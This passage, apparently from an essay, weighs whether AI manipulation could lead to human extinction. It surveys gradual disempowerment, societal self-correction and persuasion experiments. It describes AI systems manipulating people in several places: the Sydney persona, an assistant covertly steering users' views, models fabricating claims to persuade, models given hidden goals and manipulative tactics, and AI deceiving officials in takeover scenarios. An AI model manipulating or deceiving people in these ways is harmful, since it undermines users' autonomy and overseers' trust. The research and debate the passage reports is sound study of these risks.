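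Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a society has 100 points of capacity for handling crises and loses 40 of them to a shock every five years. A healthy society repairs all 40 points before the next shock. A society that distrusts its institutions repairs only 25. In a third society, the damage also slows the repairs, which fall from 25 points to 20 and then to 15.

| Capacity left after | Healthy society | Distrustful society | Society whose repairs slow down |
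|---|---|---|---|
| Shock 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shock 2 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Shock 3 | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| Shock 4 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Shock 5 | 60 | 0 | – |

The distrustful society breaks under a shock no bigger than the first one, which it survived easily. Anyone who looked only at the last shock would therefore mistake the cause of the collapse. After the first shock, all three societies had the same 60 points left, so a visitor could not have told them apart.

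The numbers in this example were chosen to produce its result. Nobody knows how to measure a society's capacity in points, or how many points a flood of deepfakes would remove. A score of zero also means only that the society can no longer handle its own crises. It may still have neighbours who can help, and its people may build something else in its place.

### AI as a factor in other disasters

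In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that AI's existing effects are risk factors for catastrophes from other sources. A war between great powers would be a similar risk factor if it pushed the countries involved to develop more dangerous weapons. Their argument does not require AI to cause a collapse, or to become much more capable than it was in 2022.

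In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument, manipulation comes mostly from recommender systems, which learn to show people content that angers them because it keeps them looking at a screen. Angrier voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder for a parliament to pass laws against any large danger. The effect should be greatest where the response depends on the public, as in a pandemic, when millions of people have to decide whether to take a vaccine. AI could also increase tension between states, which would raise the risk of nuclear war and give developers a reason to cut corners on the safety of more advanced AI. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect little effect beyond the general damage to politics.

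In this version, a virus or a nuclear winter kills people and AI weakens the defence against it. That meets Benthall's demand that people who warn of extinction name what would cause the deaths. But the claim is modest, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much AI adds to any of these risks, and they deliberately leave out most of the ways it might reduce them. If a pandemic has a very small chance of killing everyone, that chance would still be very small even if greater public distrust doubled it.

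Martin judges social decay in general similarly, considering it highly plausible that AI will make civilisation more fragile but rating the severity as moderate to low because there is "no obvious path to existential catastrophe". The exception is the spread of dangerous weapons, which would give a failing society or an angry group within one the means to do far more damage.

### Losing influence over culture

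People could also lose control of a society that appears to be thriving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they cannot work without humans. Businesses need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to those that do not.

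Human weaknesses matter most in Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture. They treat ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, like a good recipe or a fair way to settle disputes. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities. Until now, even these harmful variants have needed living people to carry them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

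AI could remove that limit. Today, a sect that told its members to give away their food would soon run short of preachers. If AI systems wrote its sermons, befriended lonely people and answered doubts at any hour, the sect could keep recruiting no matter how many members starved. Kulveit and colleagues think fully anti-human ideologies have rarely survived long enough to cause the most harm they could, and that this might change once ideologies no longer depended on humans to spread them.

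They find an early and fairly harmless example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so the character entered the text that later models were trained on. Models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models could reproduce it easily. The example shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI to another through the people who talk about it, although Sydney is some way from an ideology that harms its followers.

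Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and to notice that social media could be addictive. Kulveit and colleagues call such lessons cultural "antibodies", and fear that AI will invent and test new ways of holding people's attention faster than societies can learn to resist them. People will also have good reasons to rely on AI. It can offer patience and affection that many of them cannot easily get from anyone else, and once friends, teachers and employers all rely on it, refusing to use it becomes lonely and expensive.

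In a mild outcome, human culture could flourish but no longer have much influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing remarkable art while remaining marginal in the countries around them. In a severe outcome, AI-made content could override people's judgement so reliably that most people are used as a resource in cultural battles they barely understand.

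Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use politics to stop it, each remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it polices AI content to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and think. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.

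Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might end in extinction. People may be unable to feed themselves if an economy run by and for AI systems outbids them for land and energy. This mechanism is clearer than Kasirzadeh's, but it requires machines that can sustain an economy without human workers, and it requires humans to fail to stop them over many years. Competition drives most of the process, and manipulation contributes mainly by making people less willing or able to resist it.

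### Whether societies would correct themselves

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the lack of resistance in these stories. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that makes harm worse. Real societies also have feedback that corrects it, as a thermostat turns the heating down when a room gets too warm. People see what a technology is doing to them, argue about it and organise, and their response changes what happens next.

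Jedlička can draw on many historical examples. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also cites reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away a freedom. An AI companion that becomes too controlling may drive its user away.

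Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes "global and permanent" disempowerment less likely. Some countries may go badly wrong, and others may learn from their mistakes.

The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh mentions corrective feedback in a footnote and allows for temporary recoveries. But corrective feedback plays almost no part in her scenario. If the second shock in the worked example frightened the distrustful society into repairing 40 points each time instead of 25, its capacity would stay at 45 after every later shock, and it would never collapse. The outcome therefore depends on whether damage slows repairs or speeds them up, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues show that it must slow them.

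But resistance does not always correct anything. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting direct effect, and the looms stayed in use. Conflict can also be disastrous in itself. Jedlička imagines a clash between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who want to destroy it, and suggests that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička also warns that survivorship bias may lead us to believe that societies correct themselves, because we live in one that has managed it so far.

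The best reply to Jedlička is that manipulation erodes what societies need to correct it. The Hollywood writers knew what the studios were proposing, trusted their union to bargain for them, and could expect the studios to honour a contract. A movement against AI-driven manipulation would have to organise on platforms full of swarms. Its opponents could invent supporters of their own, discredit its leaders with faked recordings, or claim that the whole protest was run by bots. Schroeder and colleagues admit that even experts find it hard to tell a coordinated swarm from a genuine burst of grassroots activity. Bales makes the same point about governments, which struggle to act on a problem when the public disagrees about whether it exists.

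This reply works better for economic harm than for covert manipulation. Workers who lose their jobs to an AI system know it, even in a society where people believe very little of what they read, so job losses should provoke the kind of resistance Jedlička describes. Reactance requires people to feel pressured, however, and covert manipulation is designed to prevent that. Someone who got a false belief from a swarm, or whose AI companion has slowly changed what he wants, may feel that nothing has happened to him.

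For the damage to become permanent, though, this erosion would have to happen nearly everywhere. If even one large country kept its courts, elections and newspapers working, people elsewhere could compare their lives with life there. Caplan argues that such comparisons helped weaken earlier tyrannies, so to last, a regime would have to hide that country from its people or conquer it.

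## The case that manipulation is harmful but does not threaten human survival

Critics of the extinction argument can accept that AI swarms will spoil elections and that chatbots will cheat lonely people, and still doubt that anyone, human or machine, could steer enough people for long enough to cause human extinction. Their case rests mostly on four limits on influence that predate AI: attention is scarce, people check what they hear, rival persuaders work against one another, and societies learn from being fooled. Some critics instead ask how exactly everyone would die.

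### Whether anyone is listening

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can change minds but calls this the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view the person already holds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to sit through the conversation.

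The number of people who read a message limits how many it can win over. Suppose a campaign sends a message to a million people, 2 per cent of them read it, and 5 per cent of those readers change their minds. The campaign has won over 1,000 people. A message twice as persuasive would win over 2,000, and one that convinced every reader would win over only 20,000, because the other 980,000 people never read it. AI could save campaigns a useful amount of money, but the cost of reaching people keeps the saving from being revolutionary. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once this cost is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

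People already choose to give AI assistants their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tested whether an assistant could use that attention to change people's views. They gave people an assistant for everyday use and secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Those users' views barely changed. The assistant had few chances to raise the subject, and a passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. These users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the manipulation easier to notice.

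Velez and colleagues had told their assistant to be discreet, and they admit that a determined company might do better by training a model to persuade. Still, their result shows a gap in the reply, because someone who asks an assistant for a risotto recipe is paying attention to the assistant but not to the central bank.

The reply is much stronger when the target is one well-placed person. An official deciding whether to let an AI system manage part of the power grid may ask an AI assistant for advice. The assistant then doesn't have to get the official's attention or raise the subject. Scarce attention gives the public some protection against mass persuasion, but almost none to someone who asks an AI for advice on an important decision.

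### What people check before they believe

People who do hear a message may be harder to fool than most of us think, as the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday*. He starts from the point that communication has to benefit listeners as well as speakers. If most of what our ancestors heard had been useless or harmful, evolution would have favoured those who stopped listening, much as some cave animals have lost their sight. Other great apes distrust one another so much that they communicate rather little.

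In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Mercier explains that humans can communicate more because they have "open vigilance". They are open to sound arguments and to sources they have reason to trust, but they also compare claims with what they already know and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. For example, a stranger can easily convince a traveller that her train now leaves from a different platform, but will struggle to convince her that her sister has poisoned someone.

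Mercier also thinks that people often hold strange beliefs without acting on them. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he described an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents and has good evidence of serious wrongdoing. That employee will probably keep quiet, for fear of being fired or, in some countries, killed. By contrast, people who say that the CIA orchestrated the 9/11 attacks publicly accuse an agency they consider all-powerful and murderous, yet they do not seem afraid of it. A coup, as in the catastrophe scenarios, needs soldiers who will follow orders, and an opinion they merely repeat online may not be enough to make them do so.

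In *Book Review*, a reviewer for the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that writers have greatly exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts his further claim that vigilance makes successful deception rare. People can be vigilant and still often be deceived, just as a bank may check every customer's signature and still lose money to good forgers.

AI might be a good forger in this sense. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's vigilance, even when nobody intends to deceive. This is only a hypothesis, but some evidence is consistent with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that whether listeners felt lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false. *Large language models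 can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) showed that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. These findings seriously weaken the idea that vigilance keeps false beliefs out. They do less to weaken Mercier's point about action, since people risk nothing by agreeing with a claim in a survey.

Long relationships pose a different problem for Mercier's account. If people judge a source partly by its record, as he describes, an assistant whose advice has nearly always been good would earn their trust, and vigilance would do little to protect them if the assistant later misled them.

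No one has shown the limits of such trust. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a single shopping session and left open whether repeated interactions would make AI more persuasive or people more sceptical. Long familiarity also helps human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues studied human persuasion between strangers, and caution that AI's advantage may not hold against human persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as a friend or a doctor. The argument from long relationships should therefore make sceptics less confident, but it does not yet refute them.

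### Persuaders who cancel out

Persuasion is usually a contest. If one side buys a better persuader, the other can buy one too, and much of the effect may disappear, as it does when both sides in a trial hire excellent lawyers. The technology journalist Carl Franzen applies this idea to extinction in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), arguing that people threatened by a hostile AI would still have many tools, including comparably powerful AI systems on their own side. He is more worried about people using AI to hurt one another. Cheap persuasion might even help the weaker side in some contests, since a small charity could afford an advocate as good as a large company's.

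The effects cancel only if the rivals have systems of similar quality, though, and nothing guarantees that. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the richest governments, companies and campaigns may get the best systems first. They also describe a less obvious danger, in which both sides have equal access but the company that supplies them decides which positions its models will argue for. Two rival parties might then use the same model and find that it makes a better case for one of them. On this point the reply to the sceptics succeeds, because competition between the parties cannot correct a bias introduced by their shared supplier.

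Rivals also have to know what was said before they can answer it. A political party can respond to a television advertisement because its staff can watch it, but they will never see a million private conversations. In the takeover scenarios, a loyal AI could warn an executive about a disloyal one only if somebody had given it access to the disloyal AI's advice.

Some of the damage from manipulation adds up even when the opponents are evenly matched. If two parties with equally good AI each convince a different tenth of voters that the other side forges ballots, the effects on the result may cancel exactly, but a fifth of voters will now distrust the count.

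### Learning to resist

People also become harder to persuade once they suspect that someone is trying to manipulate them, and a small hint can be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them, without describing the motives of the particular model they were using. This cut political persuasion by about half and had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who role-played the training of a language model also became less susceptible to AI persuasion. They seemed better at telling when to resist, and did not simply reject everything an AI said.

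Institutions can learn as well. A chatbot can manipulate people only through what it tells them, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask it the same questions at intervals and check whether its answers have become more political. This would work well against a company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions for everyone, but less well against a system that recognised the auditor or manipulated only a few people.

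The main reply is that societies adapted slowly to spam and social media, and AI may change faster than either did. Knowing that a machine wrote a message also does not seem to help people much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The contrast with Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that people need a reason to suspect the speaker's motives, which a label alone does not give them.

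But history does not settle the matter, because the warning that worked was general. People would always be behind if they had to learn a new defence against each new model, but a habit of asking what an adviser stands to gain might protect them against many models at once. Even so, half of the persuasive effect remained after the warning, and people can learn from their first mistakes only if society survives them. Slow adaptation is therefore a serious objection if catastrophe is expected within a few years, but less so if the damage is expected to build up over decades.

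### Slow institutions and the case for resilience

Some researchers think the pace of events will depend less on what AI can do than on how quickly people and organisations can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an early version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They called AI "normal" because they objected to treating it as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

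*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes two camps. One, which includes both the heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to change. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and expects technology to fit around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan join neither camp and take both AI and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. They think the useful question is whether anyone can make the trials faster and keep them safe.

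They concede that advanced AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their own first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. Changing someone's mind permanently is a fairly open-ended task, so if the gap persists, persuasion should improve more slowly than mathematics or programming. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to check this, because researchers can compare what AI does in experiments with what happens in the world.

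Applied to manipulation, the argument is reassuring about any plan that needs many organisations to act together. A propagandist with a highly capable AI would still need an army to follow orders, a parliament to pass a budget and courts to accept a lie. The argument is less reassuring about organisations that change quickly, such as the companies that build AI, which use it early and heavily and are where the takeover scenarios begin. It is also less reassuring about criminals, who can adopt new software without an organisation's approval.

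Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience than on slow institutions, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making a few companies' models safe and keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands will not be enough, and society will also need defences that work when a harmful model is already in circulation. In the risk formula, resilience lowers vulnerability but does not change the hazard. For instance, a power company might require two engineers in different buildings to approve any shutdown, so that deceiving one of them would not be enough to cause it. This rule works whether the deceiver is a fraudster, a foreign agency or an AI with its own goal, and the company can adopt it without first settling the argument about extinction.

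### The steps between AI and extinction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon had left out most of the argument. Marcus argues that even if machines are superintelligent, want to take over and cannot be unplugged, someone still has to explain how this leads to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen people who predict extinction do so with any sophistication. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but he found that part of their book weak.

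Marcus suspects that the forecasters know a lot about AI but rather little about the fields that human extinction would have to involve, such as war. Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, and asks where researchers get their extinction percentages. Marshall still says the warnings deserve attention, and Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually.

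People who believe in the danger often answer that a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a superior opponent's exact plan, but it establishes only who would win. The rules of chess define losing, whereas people who lost control to an AI might be dead, or might be alive and powerless. The analogy therefore supports the fear of takeover much better than the fear of extinction, and for extinction Marcus's demand has still not been met. A missing explanation is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it does not prove that the chance is tiny.

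Benthall, who wants the alarm directed at the virus or weapon that would do the killing, also argues that if a supervirus is possible at all, somebody might build it without AI, only a little later. On this argument, anyone who fears a supervirus should want stronger public health institutions and laws against making such things, whether a person or an AI designs them. That is sensible advice, but a delay of ten years could be long enough to develop a vaccine. AI might also increase the number of people who can build the virus, and thousands of amateurs would be much harder to monitor than a few laboratories.

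Benthall also considers the fear that AI would dominate humanity for its own ends, and asks what weakness it would exploit. Benthall describes humanity as "volatile, diverse, and resilient", and would judge how well such attempts work from the history of people dominating other people. An AI would also need electricity and spare parts, which people could sabotage, and somebody would have to pay its running costs. But people rarely sabotage a system they trust and profit from, so these obstacles would hinder an AI much less if it kept its suppliers' trust.

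## How persuasive AI is in controlled experiments

People who fear AI persuasion and people who play it down mostly cite the same experiments, in which researchers pay volunteers to chat with an AI about politics, charity or conspiracy theories. These experiments leave little doubt that AI can change minds. How it does so matters more for the argument about human weaknesses, because an AI that persuades with evidence poses a different danger from one that exploits loneliness or fear.

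### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to groups. One group talks to an AI instructed to argue for the statement, and a control group talks to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

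Suppose the first group moves from an average of 40 to 53, while the control group moves from 40 to 41. The persuasive effect is 12 percentage points (pp), because the first group would have risen by one point anyway. Random assignment matters because people who choose to argue with a political chatbot may already be open to changing their minds. Gausen called such trials the gold standard in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. An automated test can find a persuasive argument in an AI's answer, but the argument's effect will depend on who reads it and what they already thought.

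Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people in these trials. In a meta-analysis, Huang and Wang (2023) combined the results of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

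### AI against expert human persuaders

More recent systems have beaten much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell these people whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

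The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public and 87 of the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Everyone except the ordinary members of the public could win a prize of up to £1,000.

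The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat. The last column illustrates these shifts using 1,000 hypothetical people spread evenly along the scale, ten to each point, with anyone above 50 counted as a supporter. If a persuader moves everyone up by 12.9 points, the 129 people who started between 37.1 and 50 become supporters.

| Persuader | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | People out of 1,000 who change sides |
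|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 47 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 69 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 72 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 83 |
| AI | about 12.9 | – | 129 |

Real opinions are rarely spread so evenly. If all 1,000 people held strong views, at either 10 or 90, a shift of 12.9 points would not change anybody's side. In the experiments, though, AI converted more people than the example suggests. After talking to an AI, 48 per cent of initial opponents became supporters, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Many of those who switched presumably started near the middle, where some people would have crossed over anyway, since few give exactly the same rating twice.

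Participants in the fourth experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Linch's definition of superhuman persuasion requires a clear lead over the best humans on several important dimensions. AI now has such a lead in typed argument with strangers, and may have one in typed fundraising. These experiments did not test it against skilled negotiators in person or politicians addressing a crowd. The chat software also disabled copying and pasting, and prevented the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them down.

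### What gave the AI its advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims. Their deficit against the AI in the same round of the study shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points, but their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

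The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points either way.

This result suggests that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information it provided. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

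But the test changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. A slower partner also gives people time to think of objections. Even at human speed, the AI tied with a group of champion debaters, so it must argue very well without the extra words.

An earlier study had also pointed to information as a source of AI's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three UK experiments with 76,977 participants in total. They varied the models and their instructions to find out what made some more persuasive than others. Participants' views shifted by about 10 points on average, which Simon compares to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it.

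| Change to the AI | Added persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

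Post-training is the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a very large body of text. The researchers trained a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose between draft replies. With this help, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. This may be the study's most worrying result for misuse, because anyone who can build such a system can avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

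Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use a lot of information, its share fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects that a model told to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and invents the rest. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

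### Votes, conspiracy theories and petitions

People's votes may be harder to change than their opinions of an obscure policy. Rand and another group of colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters before national elections in three countries, in an experiment published in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved Americans who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 1.5 to 4 points, and Canadians and Poles by about 10. The larger American shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so knowing this did not protect them completely.

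Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Perhaps they had heard fewer arguments about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. People who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade, and chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive.

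Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether an AI needs true facts to persuade people. Costello and colleagues asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When its instructions allowed it to lie, an ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 per cent to 99 per cent in a single conversation.

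In a version of the experiment without safeguards, people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against. Their trust in AI also rose more. They had chosen a theory they found partly believable, and they seem to have enjoyed having the AI agree with their suspicions.

Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, without making the AI significantly less persuasive when it argued against the theory. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. After a corrective conversation, the misled participants believed the theory less than they had at the start, and the one who had reached 99 per cent ended at 10 per cent.

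People can change their opinions without acting on them, as Mercier's doubts about conspiracy believers suggest. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

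The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly large commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Across strategies and models, larger effects on attitudes did not go with larger effects on signing.

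The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. The effect on signing matters for political violence or a coup, since an organiser may need only to push existing sympathisers into acting. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so the experiment cannot show whether AI could push sympathisers that far, let alone persuade a loyal officer to join a coup.

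### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within a month, but some of it lasts. In the study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third remained after a month in the American election experiment. An earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people whom an AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory still believed it less two months later.

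The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the example of 1,000 evenly spread people, 129 would change sides on the day of the conversation, but only 19 would still be on the new side months later. The effect on donations had also disappeared when researchers gave people another £1 and asked again.

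An effect of 1.9 percentage points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is rather impressive, and it could decide a close election if everyone had the conversation. But it is far from the lasting control over people that a takeover would require. The experiments do not show what happens when someone hears the same case every week. Repetition might sustain or increase the effect, or it might bore people. The assistant that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks barely changed its users' views, although it seldom had a chance to argue.

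If an attack needs only one decision, it may not matter that the effect of persuasion fades. An official who was persuaded to approve a dangerous shipment could not undo the approval by changing their mind months later.

### Good arguments or exploited weaknesses

In experiments, AI was little or no more persuasive when it knew more about people. We would expect a much larger gain if it won people over by finding their individual weaknesses. The study of 19 models gave some of them a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

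*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides some contrary evidence. People rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to the politician behind them. The difference in donations was about $2 in every $100 for a typical difference in how liberal people were. This effect is small, and people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

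The evidence on manipulative tactics is also mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. All the AI persuaders had a hidden goal, but only some had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

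In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the explicitly manipulative AI's messages used a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent of the other AI's. The two usually changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally, though the manipulative AI was better at reversing people's preferences between supplements and at strengthening their investment choices. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attempts to make people doubt their surroundings or turn them against another group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and an AI may have appealed to fear because it was already losing the argument.

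Overall, the experiments give stronger support to the claim that AI argues well than to the claim that it exploits weaknesses. In the contest with human experts, AI kept a significant lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, so its success did not depend on a few susceptible people.

But an AI that persuades people with facts may still be exploiting a weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. That would be a weakness, and an AI could exploit it with false claims, since a person who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot check them all. False claims were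 associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

Nearly everyone has this kind of weakness, so an AI would not need to search for lonely or deluded people. It could mislead a busy official who has a long report to approve. Knowing more about an issue protects people only slightly. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But nobody in these studies was a specialist judging a claim in their own field, and an engineer may be much harder to mislead about a reactor than a voter about tax.

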